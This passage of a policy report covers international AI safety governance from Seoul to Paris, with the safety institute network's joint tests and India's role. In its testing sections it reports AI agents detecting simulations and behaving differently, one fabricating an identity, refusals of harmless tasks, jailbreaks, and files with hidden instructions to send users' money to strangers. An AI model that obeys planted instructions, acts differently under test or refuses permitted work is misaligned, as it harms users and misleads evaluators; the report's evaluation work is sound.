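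All of this wording is still legally weak. The ministers "recognise" and "acknowledge" roles, and they "plan" to share good practice and test data through their safety institutes or similar bodies. India had no safety institute in May 2024. The leaders' declaration covers particular dangers in less detail, but its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, provides for closer cooperation. In it, the ten countries and the EU said they might exchange information about models' capabilities and build tests together. This was the starting point for an international network of safety institutes.

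### The companies' commitments

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the summit. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris meeting, explaining how it assesses the risks of its frontier models, at what point it would consider a risk intolerable, and what it would do then. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below that threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The commitments let companies change their approach later if they explain the change publicly. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online collection of AI policy documents.

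Nine of the 16 companies are American and one, Zhipu.ai, is Chinese. The other six come from middle powers, as the list of home countries in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* shows:

- Canada: Cohere
- France: Mistral AI
- South Korea: Naver and Samsung Electronics
- United Arab Emirates: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute

None is Indian, and the official participants list includes no Indian company, so there is no sign that one received the text and turned it down. The British government had added more names by February 2025, and Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, gives a later total of 20 that includes the American chipmaker Nvidia.

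The six companies promised less than it seems, because the commitments apply only to frontier models and, by outside estimates, none of the six had trained one by July 2026. A company whose best model trails the leaders can keep every promise without doing anything about the models it sells. For the Emirati and Korean companies, the main benefit of signing may have been appearing on the same list as OpenAI and Google.

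The companies' home governments also gained from the commitments. The companies said they would set their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including, where appropriate, the government of the country where they have their headquarters. They would also share details too sensitive to publish with those actors. Canada, France, South Korea and the Emirates each have at least one company that has accepted these commitments. India has none, and the commitments don't oblige an American company to tell the Indian government anything beyond what it tells the public, though the company may choose to treat Indian officials as trusted actors.

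Even Britain, which was better connected and had hosted the first summit, had trouble getting the access that AI companies had promised it. Around the Bletchley summit, four developers had agreed to let the British institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had yet to do so. When the magazine asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the British technology ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Governments without such promises could expect less access than Britain.

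### The promise to propose risk thresholds

The ministers also wanted thresholds of their own. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said in the UK government's press release that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work together on the level at which a risk becomes severe. If the countries had succeeded, outsiders could have compared each company's limit with a public standard. This would have been especially useful to India because it has no company of its own to question in private.

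The promise was heavily qualified. The ministers planned to identify thresholds with companies, academics and civil society, and to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. They had the "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. News reports made the commitment sound firmer. A heading in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* said the thresholds would be decided in France, and The Independent wrote that the countries would develop an internationally recognised threshold. The ministers had not promised to adopt any threshold, and they did not say what a government should do if a model crossed one.

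The work would have been difficult in any case. For biological weapons, governments would have had to choose a test and agree how much a model may improve an amateur's performance on it. They would also have needed access to the models, which most of the 27 did not have. Some results would have been too dangerous to publish. Governments had only nine months, and the ministers did not assign the task to any office or official.

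The Paris declaration of February 2025 contains no risk thresholds and does not renew the promise. Officials may have exchanged ideas in the meantime, but the 27 countries did not adopt a common standard in Paris. The plan had no secretariat to follow it up and depended on France, a host with broader interests than safety. As co-chair, India had a better opportunity than most of the 27 to raise the matter.

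EU and South Korean law instead set separate computing thresholds. The ministers in Seoul had wanted to define what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but computing thresholds do not measure that directly.

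## The network of AI safety institutes and the joint scientific report

While diplomats negotiated the summit texts, a small group of governments began testing AI models together. The group included several middle powers but not India.

### From the Seoul statement to San Francisco

The idea for the network came from the Seoul Statement of Intent, the annex to the leaders' declaration of May 2024. The text published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists steps that the ten countries and the European Union might take, such as tracking AI incidents and creating shared technical resources. They also wanted compatible testing methods, so that officials in one country could understand another's results. The leaders hoped to build "an international network among key partners" but did not name the partners.

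Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, launched the network at the Seoul summit, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Statement of Intent and were potential members, but they did not join. Kenya joined without signing it. Like India, Kenya had endorsed only the ministers' statement in Seoul, so countries absent from the leaders' session could still join.

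The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities: research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and inclusion. Members might hold joint tests and share results from their own evaluations "as appropriate". Under inclusion, they planned to share information and technical tools with countries "at all levels of development". This was the most useful promise for countries outside the network, although it gave them no right to ask for a particular result.

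The United States became the network's first chair and announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning images, sound and text made by AI. None of the money was for testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* (2024), a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency, gives the breakdown. The United States offered $3.8 million through its aid agency for work in partner countries. South Korea made the largest pledge, $7.2 million over four years, though the $11 million total includes only the first year's $1.8 million. Australia promised about $1.4 million a year, and the rest came from two foundations and a fund backed partly by AI developers.

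The American and British institutes did the most sensitive testing without the network's other eight members. In the same week, they shared early findings from their pre-release test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. TIME reported that they had studied the model's biological and cyber capabilities and found that its safeguards could be "routinely circumvented".

### Two tests of chatbots

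The network completed its first joint test, a pilot, before the San Francisco meeting. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led it, using Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had already released to the public. They tested the model's general academic knowledge, its performance in 14 languages, and whether it made up facts when asked about a text it had been given. The American institute ran the language test and found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

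The testers also found that small differences in method could change the results. This is a problem for any agreement based on joint testing, because two governments could test the same model correctly and reach different conclusions.

The second exercise, in February 2025, was much larger. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu, which is spoken mainly in southern India. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some asked for help with crimes, breaches of privacy or the theft of intellectual property, some were innocent, and others were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. A third AI model graded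 the answers, and then people who knew the language graded them too.

The human graders found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model got which score. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though results in all the languages were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in several other languages.

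The model used for automated grading disagreed with human graders on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. It often accepted harmful answers because they began with a warning. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model being tested explained what the sample would need and recommended getting legal advice. The grading model accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

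Translation raised other problems. The Canadian institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts about misuse no longer made sense in that setting. In Telugu, one model answered a question about a man in Yokohama with invented film-industry gossip, then switched to English and discussed an American actress. It is hard to say whether such a useless answer is also unsafe.

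The exercise also had a smaller strand on cybersecurity, led by the UK. France contributed one of its own tests, and Japan and South Korea translated others.

### Testing agents in 2025

By the summer of 2025, the institutes had moved on to testing AI agents. They published their third joint exercise to accompany a network meeting in Vancouver in July, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on hacking. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also names Japan as a leader of the exercise.

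*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the fraud and leaks strand. The testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools for actions such as reading files and sending money. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent was supposed to refuse. In others the request was harmless, but a file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The remaining tasks were vague or less obviously risky, such as posting a set of tweets, one of which contained a password.

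The larger model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23 per cent. The chatbot exercise used different models and tasks, so these figures are not directly comparable with the higher chatbot results. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by using its tools badly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. The pass rate therefore depends on both safety and skill, and a more skilful agent could score higher without having better safeguards.

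People and grading models also disagreed more often than before, in 15 to 41 per cent of cases depending on the grader and the language. Disagreement was usually worst in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. In one task an agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the grading models rated this as harmless. Some agents detected that they were in a simulation. One invented an identity to apply for an American social security number, then advised the user to use such simulations "responsibly and ethically". If a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, its score may poorly predict its behaviour with real customers.

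The hacking strand is the most helpful for comparing results. Institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models on two sets of practice challenges, usually ten times per challenge, and changed one setting at a time. The choice of challenge set affected the success rate more than anything else they varied. Removing one of the agent's tools or changing its instructions made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's results but not the other's.

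Results also varied between attempts. On the easier set, one model solved 49 per cent of the challenges on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 57 per cent. About five attempts removed most of the uncertainty that repetition could remove. These findings bear on the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had promised to work on. A threshold based on what a model can do would have to specify the test, the settings and the number of attempts, or governments could get different results for the same model.

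None of the three exercises measured how close a frontier model was to causing a catastrophe. Seah and colleagues write that they were mainly interested in improving the methods, rather than in the results. That was a sensible aim for institutes that had barely worked together before, though it left governments with little evidence for deciding whether to allow a particular model.

### What the middle powers contributed

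Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, went through the reports of all three exercises and recorded what each institute did. Their records for five of the members look like this:

| Institute | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models | Main contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | Ran the language, fraud and leak tests and wrote the grading guides |
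| Japan | 1 | 1 | Co-led the language test, translated prompts and ran its own tests in Japanese |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | Graded Korean answers and tested the effects of temperature and model size |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | Translated and graded Cantonese and Farsi, and helped to analyse the hacking tests |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | Graded Swahili answers and wrote ten fraud tasks with their tools |

Singapore led all three testing exercises, alone or with others, even though it has no frontier developer. Britain is the only other member that led all three. Singapore ran the tests on its own software, Moonshot, which let it decide how to grade the answers and gave it the main role in analysing them.

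In the second exercise, Kenya graded answers in Swahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, it also wrote tasks on phishing and impersonation, which brought risks familiar to Kenyans into the test. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own system and supplied the method for grading them. There is no record that Kenya could have repeated the test by itself. Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation does not give a country control over it. They want each participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work.

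Adan and colleagues' argument is persuasive about Kenya, but money cannot be the whole explanation, because Canada, a rich country with a strong AI research community, also ran no models in any exercise. Canada may have preferred to work on languages. They admit that the reports cannot settle this and may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

Even an institute that runs its own tests may be unable to act on the results. In a sample of twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found that governments had set up almost every evaluation body without the power to act on its findings. If such an institute finds a dangerous model, it has to persuade the developer or another part of the government to act.

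### Why "safety" disappeared from the network's name

The network met in San Diego in early December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). In its announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the UK government explained the change as a response to the network's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development, but did not say who had proposed the name.

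The most likely supporters of the change were Britain and the United States, which had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. By then the British body was the AI Security Institute and the American one was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so neither government had much reason to defend the word. A neutral name may also have made it easier for the United States to remain a member, but that is a guess.

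American participation had been falling. The United States helped to lead the pilot, gave only some input on the hacking analysis in the second exercise, and took no part in the third, although the testers used American software for one set of hacking challenges. The UK became Network Coordinator in San Diego. As a result, middle powers' most regular technical partner is now the UK, which gets its access to American models by agreement and has no legal authority over most of the companies that make them.

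The network's stated purpose also changed. In 2024 its members wanted to understand the risks of advanced AI and reduce harm. A year later, the British announcement put more emphasis on public trust, which it called vital to AI adoption. The work itself changed less, since the joint tests had been about measurement from the start.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has since published the members' points of agreement in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026). These include setting a clear objective for each test, describing the method so that others can repeat it, and checking results across languages and cultures. The members had not settled how much to publish about dangerous capabilities. They also disagreed about "risk models", which explain how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Without a risk model, a government may know that an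 AI model solves 60 per cent of a set of puzzles but not whether that result is cause for concern.

The members planned to meet again at the New Delhi summit. Later in 2026 they gathered in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide is for independent evaluators and covers choosing tests, comparing results, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping records. Middle powers wrote some of the accompanying papers. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding details that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. The French advised testers with little money to start by asking which decision their results would inform.

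Adan and colleagues found no joint test published after July 2025. The network has thus moved from running tests towards writing advice about them. This change does non-members little harm and may even benefit them, because anyone can read a public guide.

### India's institute outside the network

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics and information technology minister, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, ten weeks after the San Francisco meeting. Its hub belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme, and its spokes are universities and other partners that carry out research projects. The projects cover subjects including reducing bias, detecting deepfakes, auditing algorithms and "machine unlearning" (removing the influence of particular data from a model after training).

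This arrangement has advantages for a large country with many languages. The government can use its universities' existing expertise instead of hiring a large central staff. The projects also fit the concern about harm to users that India raised at Bletchley. They are less suited to examining an unreleased frontier model, which would require a secure place to work, substantial computing power and a team that the developer trusts with its secrets. Adan and colleagues note a related problem with the African projects they studied, which is that a grant can pay for a good evaluation, but when it ends there may be nobody left to test the next model.

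India is not a member of the network. UK AISI's list from the 2026 Seoul meeting has the same ten members as the original San Francisco list. India had no institute when the network began, which may explain why it was not a founder, but it has had one for most of the time since. Kenya's membership suggests that the network is not only for rich countries or those with a leading AI company.

India's absence is a loss for both sides. The testers examined models in Telugu and then in Hindi, India's most widely spoken language, without an Indian institute taking part. Telugu and Hindi were two of the three languages in which automated grading of agents was least reliable. Adan and colleagues do not claim that India's absence caused the errors, but Indian researchers would have been well placed to catch them. They could also have contributed tasks about the kinds of fraud common in India, as Kenya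 did for its own region.

Joining the network would have given India experience and some influence over testing methods, but it would not have solved the larger problem of access to unreleased American models. All the models that the network has named in its joint tests were already public, and most of those it did not name were open-weight. To test an unreleased American model, India would still need an agreement with the developer or with a government that already has such an agreement.

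### The International AI Safety Report

India has a more regular place in the other project that came out of Bletchley, the scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries, including India, noted the interim version and resolved to work together on future reports. The ten governments behind the Statement of Intent went slightly further, saying they intended to use such assessments to guide their policies "where appropriate".

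About thirty governments, together with the EU, the UN and the OECD, nominate people to an expert advisory panel. For the 2025 edition, India nominated Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Panel members comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what the report contains. This protects the science from diplomatic bargaining, and it means that nominating an expert does not commit a government to the report's conclusions. The UN has since created its own scientific panel.

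The 2026 edition treats the dangers of frontier AI as more immediate than the Bletchley Declaration did. Schwab and colleagues cite it in their account of these dangers, which includes help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and models that resist correction or shutdown. The report says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. It also warns that models have become better at telling a test from real use, a problem the institutes had met on a small scale with their agents. It is more cautious about loss of control, because experts disagree widely about its likelihood.

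For a country without access to unreleased models, the report is probably the best public summary of the evidence. Its weakness is that much of this evidence comes from the developers. A panel member from India can question the report's interpretation of a company's test but cannot repeat the test.

### Singapore's meeting of American and Chinese researchers

China takes part in the summits but does not belong to the institute network. Singapore, which is a member, included Chinese scientists in a separate meeting it hosted in April 2025. The participants came from several countries and included researchers from American and Chinese universities and from leading AI companies. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in May, resulted from this meeting.

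The participants divided the work into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of them after release. They reasoned that rivals can share some safety research without giving up a competitive advantage, much as competing aircraft makers cooperate to prevent crashes. For example, developers in both Beijing and San Francisco could use a method for checking whether a model obeys a shutdown order. Other safety research is harder to share. A better test for hacking ability, for instance, can also help a developer build a better hacking tool.

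Singapore had some advantages as a host. Its institute had already shown that it could run international tests, and a major AI conference was taking place there that week, so many of the researchers were in the city anyway. Because Singapore invited scientists instead of diplomats, it did not have to ask the American or Chinese government to approve a text. But this also meant that neither government promised to fund the research or to let the other's experts examine its companies' models.

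## Paris in 2025, co-chaired by France and India

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with Narendra Modi as co-chair. Modi was the first leader from the Global South to have that role. India and China endorsed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused to. The statement contained almost no demands on frontier developers, so the two refusals did little direct damage to AI safety. The American refusal mattered more to middle powers, because the government with authority over most of the leading companies had not accepted their text on AI governance.

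### How France widened the summit

Bletchley and Seoul had been fairly small meetings with a strong focus on dangerous models. The French planned something closer to a UN climate conference, with about 100 countries, two science days, a cultural weekend and many side events. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*, they organised the work into five streams: public services, jobs, culture and innovation, trust, and international governance. Safety had no stream of its own and presumably came under trust.

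Some of the organisers thought earlier summits had exaggerated the dangers. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". Banners in the main hall carried the slogan "AI Science, not Science Fiction". *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet for the British defence think tank RUSI, says that the French sidelined the scientists behind the International AI Safety Report. The programme also included no follow-up from the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before Paris.

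France had commercial reasons for the change, as South Korea had before it. Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced €200 billion for Europe. Campos and Touzet call the summit a successful fundraiser and also see it as Macron's chance to promote a "third way" beyond American or Chinese leadership. Investors and developing countries had more reason to attend a meeting about opportunities than one about catastrophes.

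Macron still wanted rules, telling the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward," according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, but he also urged Europe to simplify its own regulation. The French foreign ministry described France's position on AI as inclusive, sustainable and trusted, and wanted international governance to use existing bodies such as the UN and the Global Partnership on AI. Both include many middle powers, but neither had access to unreleased models.

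### What India gained as co-chair

The hosts of the Seoul summit had not invited Modi to the leaders' session. Nine months later, he gave the opening address in Paris and announced that India would host the next summit (Embassy of India, Paris, 2025), so India could help shape two summits in a row. An Indian official also co-led the working group on governance, and India became a founding member of the summit's main new initiative, on AI in the public interest.

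Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, attributes the choice of India partly to the two governments' long effort to build closer ties. Modi was guest of honour at France's national day in 2023, Macron attended India's Republic Day in January 2024, and their ministries had agreed to cooperate on AI and high-performance computing. France also gained a partner that could speak for poorer countries. In Nikkei Asia's *Modi calls for AI governance and standards at Paris AI summit*, Patrizia Cogo, a researcher in Barcelona, said India was "putting on the table" the interests of many countries outside the conversation.

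It is hard to tell how much of the final statement India wrote. The statement covers access, open models and public digital services, which were already Indian themes, but France promoted them too. India's clearest gain was the right to host the next summit. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, told reporters in Paris that the summit was a "re-balancing of the approach towards AI" and that the time was therefore right for India to hold the next one.

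### The Verdier-Singh working group

For seven months before the summit, Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, and Abhishek Singh, a senior MeitY official, led a working group on AI governance. Its members were 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. Singh and Verdier summarised its work in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

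The group set out to find points of agreement and to map the areas in which AI needs governing, from technical standards to public policy, so that others could see gaps and overlaps. The results were meant to inform later work, notably at the UN. The members decided at the outset that "governance" could include codes of conduct, voluntary promises, shared good practice and open standards as well as regulation, so governments could take part whether or not they wanted an AI law.

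Their map starts with five principles: inclusive growth, human rights and the rule of law, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. These match the headings of the OECD's existing AI principles, so this part added little. The members then added subjects that matter more to countries that import AI, including linguistic diversity, market structure and democratic access to AI resources. They also concluded that public infrastructure, open standards and skills are as important to good governance as written commitments. This is close to the Indian government's own view, since it is proud of the cheap public digital services it has built.

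The group made less progress on how countries with different laws could work together. Discussions on making national standards and policies compatible were "inconclusive", as were those on reconciling global rules with national preferences. Singh and Verdier nevertheless wrote that the world must establish a strong, inclusive global framework for AI governance. They said the case for designing a governance system seemed clear to them as co-chairs, but admitted that the group never properly debated it. The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, quoted their call for a global framework as though it came from the summit's final statement. It doesn't appear there, so governments were not agreeing to it when they endorsed the statement.

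The group also compiled a review of existing governance initiatives, based on self-reports from the organisations running them. Its rapporteurs decided not to publish the review because they had neither the capacity nor the authority to check these reports. They left it available to the group's members and UN officials, but governments outside the group could not use it to see which initiatives worked.

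A map of governance ranks below even shared science about models on the list of forms of oversight, because it gives no government new evidence about what a model can do. The group had the governments, companies and seven months needed to work on the risk thresholds promised in Seoul, but its co-chairs do not mention thresholds in their summary.

### Modi's opening address

Modi began with an example of bias, saying that an AI app asked to draw someone writing with their left hand will probably draw a right-handed person because right-handers dominate the training data. He then called for "collective global efforts to establish governance and standards" that would uphold shared values, address risks and build trust. He argued that these efforts were needed because AI was spreading at unprecedented speed and countries depended deeply on one another. The full text is on the website of the Prime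 Minister of India.

He then said that governance was also about promoting innovation and "ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South", where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. He asked countries to pool resources and talent, develop open-source systems, build unbiased datasets, and deal with cyber security, disinformation and deepfakes. India already pools computing power through a public-private scheme that offers it to start-ups and researchers at an affordable price. He offered to share the country's experience with other countries, but did not offer them the computing power itself.

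A call for "governance and standards" could cover anything from a voluntary code to foreign inspectors, but Modi's specific requests were much weaker than inspections. Pooling talent and data fits shared science, the first of the five forms, and nothing he asked for would have let a government examine a frontier model before its release. Fourteen months earlier in New Delhi, he had wanted protocols for testing frontier AI, completed within a time limit. In Paris he didn't mention frontier AI, testing or a deadline, although the models had become more capable since then. Krishnan was more explicit at his briefing, saying that the focus "has to be primarily on innovation", that regulation was secondary for now, and that existing Indian laws already covered part of the problem.

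One possible reason for the change is that India had begun to see itself as a builder of models. Modi told the summit that the country was developing its own large language model. A few weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised the industry with a strong and apparently cheap model, and Ray writes that India was looking for its own DeepSeek moment. A government that hopes to catch up has less reason to ask for rules that might later bind its own companies. This explanation is an inference, and a co-chair's courtesy to guests with opposing views may explain some of the vagueness.

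Modi's support for open-source systems has mixed consequences for oversight. India could test an open-weight model, like those in the institutes' joint tests, without an American company's permission. But a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards. Modi recommended openness to increase trust and transparency and did not discuss these risks.

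Modi spent two sentences near the end of his speech on the most extreme risk. He said that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but that only humans hold the key to their shared future. He asked for a sense of responsibility but gave no reason to think that people would keep control of a more capable system. At the Seoul summit, India had endorsed a much more detailed treatment of that danger.

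### What the Paris statement contains

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) sets six priorities:

- access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on work and labour markets
- AI that is sustainable for people and the planet
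- international cooperation on governance

The most substantial initiative was a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, meaning projects that serve the public but that companies may have little reason to fund. Its nine founding members were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The platform would support data, computing power, audits, skills and model development. Macron launched it as Current AI with $400 million from public and private backers, according to Ray, who also lists Switzerland among the countries involved. This was the first large funding for the access agenda at any of the summits. The French investment that Macron announced was more than 280 times as large, but it was for commercial AI and its investors will expect a return.

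The governments also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, set up with the International Energy Agency, and wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They reaffirmed plans for a global dialogue and an independent scientific panel on AI at the UN.

The priority on market concentration could have more force. In June 2024 France's competition authority found that a few large companies controlled much of generative AI, from chips and data to the finished product. India's competition regulator was considering a law on digital markets like the European one. Competition law gives a country some power over foreign companies that want its customers. But it deals with prices and unfair advantages, so a company can obey it and still release a dangerous model. The statement does not require any government to act on concentration.

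The Paris statement contains almost nothing on frontier risk and never uses the word "frontier". The only danger the governments name is to "information integrity", which covers false and misleading content. They do not mention biological weapons, loss of control, the institutes' joint tests or the International AI Safety Report, which had appeared the month before. They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety but only "note" the voluntary commitments that companies made there. A footnote limits the text to civil uses of AI. The statement therefore supports shared science, mainly about energy and jobs, and adds nothing to joint testing. India's endorsements in Seoul still stood, but the statement gave India no new wording on dangerous models to use in dealings with a developer.

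Officials had settled this text well before the leaders spoke. A draft dated 30 January, published by Transformer, matches the final version almost word for word. The EU's member governments had all approved the Union's endorsement by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Neither Modi's speech on 11 February nor the American one that followed could have influenced the wording.

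### How many countries endorsed it

The final official list has 58 countries, including the Vatican and all 27 EU members, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. It appears in the French version of the declaration, the AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025).

Another official list, apparently an earlier one, has 73 numbered entries. It names 57 countries, with Estonia listed twice and Cambodia missing. The other fifteen entries are organisations, including the UN, the OECD, the company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po. The final list omits all of these except the EU and the African Union Commission.

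This explains most of the disagreement in the press. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gives 58 countries. The BBC's figure of 60 "countries" matches the final list if the two unions are included. The Wire and AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) both give 61, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counts 64 signatories, including the two unions. Neither official list supports 61 or 64 as a number of countries. Nikkei Asia's "more than 100" is the number of countries that took part.

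Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 also endorsed the Paris statement. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States did not.

### Why the United States refused

Reuters reported that the American government did not immediately give a reason for not signing the summit statement. The Wire cites a Financial Times report in which an unnamed official said the Americans disliked the wording on international collaboration and multilateralism. Other reports pointed to the references to "sustainable and inclusive" AI. Either explanation fits Vice-President JD Vance's speech.

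Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off" and promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States with American chips (Vance, *Remarks*, 2025). He said America wanted partners and international rules, provided the rules helped companies create AI. He also warned other countries against working on AI with authoritarian governments, plainly meaning China. The American team reportedly did not include technical staff from the US AI safety institute (Digital Watch, *China looks to build consensus on AI at Global Summit*).

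For middle powers, the most important passage of Vance's speech was about American companies abroad. He said his government was troubled by reports that some foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on these companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". A country without a frontier developer has few ways to influence a model besides setting conditions for selling it within its borders. Vance was warning that even this could lead to a dispute with Washington. His examples were the EU's laws on online content and personal data, but the warning would also apply to an Indian rule requiring safety tests.

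### Why Britain refused

Britain objected for almost the opposite reason. A spokesman for the prime minister, quoted in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough to address "harder questions" about national security. Britain did endorse separate Paris agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. In a July letter to a member of the House of Lords, a minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), gave the same reasons and added that Britain had agreed with much of the statement.

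Britain's complaint about security is accurate, since the Paris text names no threat from weapons or hacking. Its complaint about governance is less convincing, because the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain praised and which came from a summit it hosted, did not explain how global governance would work either. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to identify what the government disagreed with in the Paris statement. Neither the spokesman nor Twycross gave any wording that Britain would have accepted.

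Many people suspected that Britain was following the Americans. The government denied it: "This isn't about the US." But it was trying to stay on good terms with the Trump administration during a dispute over tariffs, and UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, formerly of the British safety institute, had told Transformer that if the Americans refused, Britain should strongly consider refusing too. He complained that the draft contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. Relations with Washington may have influenced the decision, but the two governments gave different reasons. The United States objected to regulation and, reportedly, to multilateral commitments, while Britain asked for more substance on governance and security.

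By refusing to sign, Britain also made it harder for middle powers that wanted a stronger text to find an ally, because it had the best-connected safety institute and could have pushed publicly for a paragraph on testing. Campos and Touzet, however, read the refusal as a possible sign that Britain would defend what it had begun at Bletchley, and suggested that it might join the EU in a bloc for managing AI risks.

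### Why China could endorse it

China had stayed out of both Seoul texts but endorsed this one. Xi Jinping sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, who told the summit China would work with others to promote development, safeguard security and share the achievements of AI, according to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025). Zhang also promoted China's 2023 governance initiative. At a side event, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, said AI safety governance should rise above geopolitics, according to the summary in CISS, Tsinghua University's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025).

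The Paris text suited China. It gives a prominent place to the UN, where every government has a seat, and China's foreign ministry had said beforehand that it wanted to help carry out the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The text also has no equivalent of the passage on outside testing that ministers had accepted in Seoul. China could therefore appear more cooperative than the United States without opening any of its models to foreign examination.

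India and China had now endorsed the same text for overlapping reasons, since both wanted wider access to AI and a larger role for developing countries. Their endorsements don't mean they agreed on oversight of frontier models, because the text contains almost nothing about it.

### Whether Paris abandoned safety

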